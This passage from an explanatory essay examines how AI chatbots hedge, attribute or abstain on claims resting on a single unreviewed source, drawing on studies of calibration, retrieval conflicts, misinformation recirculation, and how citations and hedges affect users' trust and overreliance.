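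The 70 percent figure is invented, though. If some kinds of single-source claims, perhaps entries copied from a census, were also true 95 percent of the time, giving them lower confidence would make the score worse.

### Probability, attribution and abstention

A chatbot can express doubt about the hamlet's population in several ways. One is a probability hedge, such as "The population was probably 27." The reader learns roughly how confident the model is, but not whether the doubt concerns the web page or the model's memory.

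The attribution "According to a two-sentence Wikipedia article, the population was 27" gives readers a source to check, but no estimate of how likely the figure is to be right. Readers who know how such short articles get written can make that estimate themselves, but others may just see the word "Wikipedia" and feel reassured.

A model that abstains by saying "I don't know" keeps the reader from believing a false figure, but it also hides that a figure exists. The reader can't tell whether the model found nothing or found a page and distrusted it.

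For a claim that few people have checked, the most useful hedge is usually to name the source, especially with a note that no other source turned up. A model could add a probability if it had a good estimate of how often pages of that kind are right. A model answering from memory usually has no source to name, so it can only give a probability or abstain.

### Whether the wording matches the model's confidence

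*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band et al., 2024) defines a model's text as calibrated if it enables its readers to make calibrated predictions. Much of the later research examines the narrower question of whether a model's wording matches its own internal confidence.

*MetaFaith* (2025) scores this as

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

where the average covers every assertion in the answer. Its example is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which makes one firm assertion and one hedged one. If the wording rated 1.0 and 0.5 for decisiveness, and the model's confidence was 1.0 and 0.9, the score would be 0.8, because the model was surer of the date than it sounded.

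Researchers often estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how many answers agree with the first. This works poorly for claims from little-checked pages. A model with the hamlet's article in its input would probably answer 27 every time, which would count as complete confidence. It could then state the figure without hedging and get a perfect score for faithfulness, even if only 70 percent of claims from such pages were true.

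Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined whether models use hedging phrases consistently, even if they don't use them as people do. If a model always said "perhaps" when it was 90 percent sure, the word would still be useful. They tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions, calculated the average confidence behind each phrase, and used that average to predict the model's confidence when it used the phrase again. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 11 percentage points on average within the same set of questions and by 26 points on different sets. A user who had learned what GPT-5 meant by "likely" on one subject would therefore often misread it on another.

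Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 8 and 12 points, but this is less impressive than it looks because the average confidence behind its different phrases varied very little. The phrases were therefore easy to predict but, much like saying 82.5 percent about everything, hardly distinguished one answer from another.

Most of the models ranked their phrases in a similar order across sets of questions, but Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For models like these, a reader can learn something from whether a sentence contains a hedge, but much less from which hedge it is.

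Developers can also adjust the wording after the model has answered. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that did this better than instructions in the prompt, but its accuracy depends on the initial confidence estimate. The most robust estimate tested in the paper also came from repeated sampling, so it too could be too high when the model consistently repeats a claim that rests on a single page.

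Consistent answers can also be fragile. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. The model's answers held up better if it could also answer related questions, so answers about subjects like the hamlet, about which there is little else to know, may be more fragile.

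### When the retrieved evidence conflicts

A model's confidence should usually fall when its sources disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested this with four open models of 7 or 8 billion weights, which had to give their confidence as a percentage with each answer. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. With ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia, the average gap was over 40 percentage points for every model. A model with that gap might give 90 percent confidence and be right half the time.

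That measure doesn't account for sharpness, since assigning 82.5 percent to everything would give a gap of zero. So Liu and colleagues also calculated the chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models averaged between 0.55 and 0.68. The two separate confidences in the example above would score 0.72 if ties counted as half.

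They then gave two of the models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two other passages. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, the models made more mistakes, but their stated confidence stayed about the same. When the extra passages were irrelevant, or on the right topic but without the answer, their stated confidence rose. This resembles the effect of repeated tables in the laboratory tests, since the added text contained no support for the answer.

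*URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in retrieval systems, reports a different result. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the ten a system had retrieved made most systems less accurate and less certain on two of three datasets. The results may differ because the two models in the controlled *NOVA* test always had a passage with the right answer, whereas ordinary retrieval may not find one. Neither experiment varied how thoroughly the passages had been checked, so they can't show whether a model's confidence falls when the only evidence is a single unreviewed page.

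Liu and colleagues trained the models to follow a set of rules, which improved calibration. Under one rule, when passages conflict, the model should answer as it would have without them, because it can't determine which is right. This is reasonable for well-known facts but would work badly for the hamlet. If one retrieved page gave the census figure and another a misprint, the model would have to ignore both and rely on a memory it probably doesn't have. It would be more useful to compare the sources' reliability or report both figures.

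### How models read other people's hedges

Models also read hedged text, and a hedge does little good if they ignore it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (July 2026), Du, Wastl and colleagues tested this with 3,462 false statements, each phrased in 19 ways. "The capital of France might be London" is weakly worded, "My brother believes the capital of France is London" reports someone's belief, and "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London" appeals to an authority. After each statement, the researchers asked the model whether the true answer was right and whether the false one was. They counted the model as persuaded only if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one.

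Across 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, weak wording and reports of someone's belief persuaded models significantly less than the average phrasing, while appeals to authority persuaded them more. This is roughly how a careful reader would respond. "I've heard that", which also signals weak evidence, made no significant difference. Models were also easier to persuade with commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and with the tone people use for small children, though neither is evidence that a claim is true.

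The test used only facts that the model already knew, so it had a reason from memory to reject "might be London" that it lacks for "the population might be 27". The questions were also yes-or-no, so a model couldn't show that a hedge had led it to moderate confidence.

### Cautious wording that keeps the false claim

A hedge can lower a reader's confidence in a claim without stopping the claim from spreading. In an October study, *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) simulated small communities in which AI writers produced short articles from a mixture of accurate and false accounts. Four models covered 12 facts over five rounds. In one version, each round's articles became part of the next round's material, while in the other, original source excerpts took their place. Both versions kept supplying three times as many false accounts as accurate ones.

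| Final-round articles (96 per version) | Original excerpts | Recirculated articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 |
| Explicitly rejected it | 15 | 18 |

With recirculation, more articles contained the false claim, but fewer endorsed it. Articles typically attributed the claim instead, as in "Most community posts place the event in Houston", which appeared in an article about a NASA briefing that had taken place in Washington. That sentence accurately described the writer's material, but it also passed the wrong city on to the next writer.

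The evidence for recirculation as a cause is modest. Complete false claims increased by 7.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 2.1 to 13.5, but one model, Kimi-K2.6, accounted for six of the seven extra articles. Endorsement fell by 8.3 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 22.9 to a rise of 6.3, so the change could be due to chance. The more striking result is that, without any recirculation, writers who kept receiving the false claim repeated it in 85 of 96 articles, though most did so without endorsing it.

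Liu also tried removing the false detail from earlier articles, for example by changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location". This made almost no difference on the 12 main facts, because the writers could still find the detail in their other sources. "Houston" reappeared in the same sentence of one later article.

If ten articles report that "some sources give the population as 72," a program that counts sources but extracts only the number could treat them as ten votes for 72. To prevent this, it has to keep the attribution with the claim.

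### What citations and warnings do to trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Participants read answers from Google's AI search on nine subjects, such as gun control and vaccines, and rated their trust in each answer on a seven-point scale. The text was the same for everyone, but some people also saw reference links or colored highlighting.

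Links raised trust by 0.09 points on average, and whether all of them were valid made no significant difference. But the researchers had replaced only one link in each altered answer, with either a broken link or an irrelevant page, so participants who didn't open the links could easily have missed it. The result shows that unchecked links make people trust an answer more, but not that people would fail to notice if every link were fake.

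The researchers highlighted statements with valid references in green and statements with conflicting evidence online in orange. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points. Trust was 0.34 points lower when an answer had only orange highlights than when it had both colors. Some loss of trust was appropriate, since the orange statements were disputed. But participants rated whole answers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they doubted the right sentences.

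Participants read that orange meant Google had found either content that was likely different from the statement or no relevant content. This explanation is a particular problem for little-checked claims, because a statement that other pages contradict would look the same as one that nobody else has written about. The hamlet's population, for example, would be orange even if it was correct.

People who saw highlighting also spent about five seconds less on each answer than those who saw plain text, so the marks apparently didn't prompt closer reading. But they had no links to follow, because the researchers had removed the references from the highlighted answers. People who got links spent about six seconds longer than those who saw plain text.

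In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers together with the user's next message. Of the answers that made a checkable claim, 31.9 percent appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a written web address. Some records may have lost their links when users exported them, so the true share could be higher. Phrases such as "research suggests" look like attributions but don't tell the reader which page to look up.

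Naming a source may not prompt much checking either. *Who says that's true?*, Technion university's account of a study of chatbot users, reports that they often settled for a familiar website name and almost never asked for evidence. For the hamlet, "according to Wikipedia" could lead such a user to put too much trust in one person's reading of a census table. "According to a Wikipedia article with one editor" would describe the evidence better, if the system had that information.

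### Whether hedges reduce overreliance

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges help people reach the right answer. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some saw answers from an AI search engine that was right half the time. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

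| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without the AI still did best, so the hedges reduced overreliance without eliminating it.

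The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. The hedges helped because they made people more sceptical of an AI that deserved scepticism. In the first-person group, participants' accuracy was 3.0 points lower on hedged answers than on plain ones when the AI was right, and 8.4 points higher when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a more accurate system, random hedges would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74 percent of the time. The estimates are rough, but they show why a reliable system needs to put its hedges on the claims most likely to be wrong.

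The wording of the hedge also affected how participants explained it. Those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting or unreliable information, or the difficulty of the question (51.5 against 41.3 percent). Those who saw first-person hedges more often blamed limitations of the AI (20.7 against 7.4 percent). For a claim from an unreviewed page, the doubt is mostly about the page, so the impersonal wording would be more accurate even though it had less effect.

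### The objection that readers stop noticing

If a chatbot hedges constantly, its users may learn to ignore the hedges. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants had less confidence in hedged answers than in plain ones, but eight questions are too few to show whether that difference would fade with long use. A proper test would follow people for weeks and vary how often the chatbot hedged.

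Frequent first-person hedges also made participants less willing to use the system again. They rated their willingness at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. One participant who saw the hedges called the AI "very non-committal". A developer who wants to keep users therefore has a reason to remove hedges even when they improve people's answers.

Records of ordinary use offer a little evidence that people still notice hedges. Biswas and Lin found that users were more likely to question an answer that expressed uncertainty, and slightly more likely to ask for confirmation than to dispute it. But chatbots may hedge most on questions where users would have doubted the answer anyway, and the data don't show how the same person's responses change over months.

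Hedging every claim would be a mistake even if readers never tired of it. Putting "probably" in every sentence is like giving every claim 82.5 percent confidence, so a reader can't use it to tell one claim from another. In the example of 200 claims, the chatbot could state the 100 well-checked claims plainly and add "I found only one source for this" to the rest. A reader who understood the note would get the best Brier score, 0.129, while one who ignored it and believed everything at 95 percent would get 0.160. If half the readers ignored the notes, the average would be 0.144, the same as if everyone had used 82.5 percent for every claim. The notes are therefore worth adding in this example as long as more than half of readers heed them.

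Current assistants may be far from giving so many warnings that readers tire of them. In the live search tests, only about a quarter of the answers that repeated invented claims included any warning.
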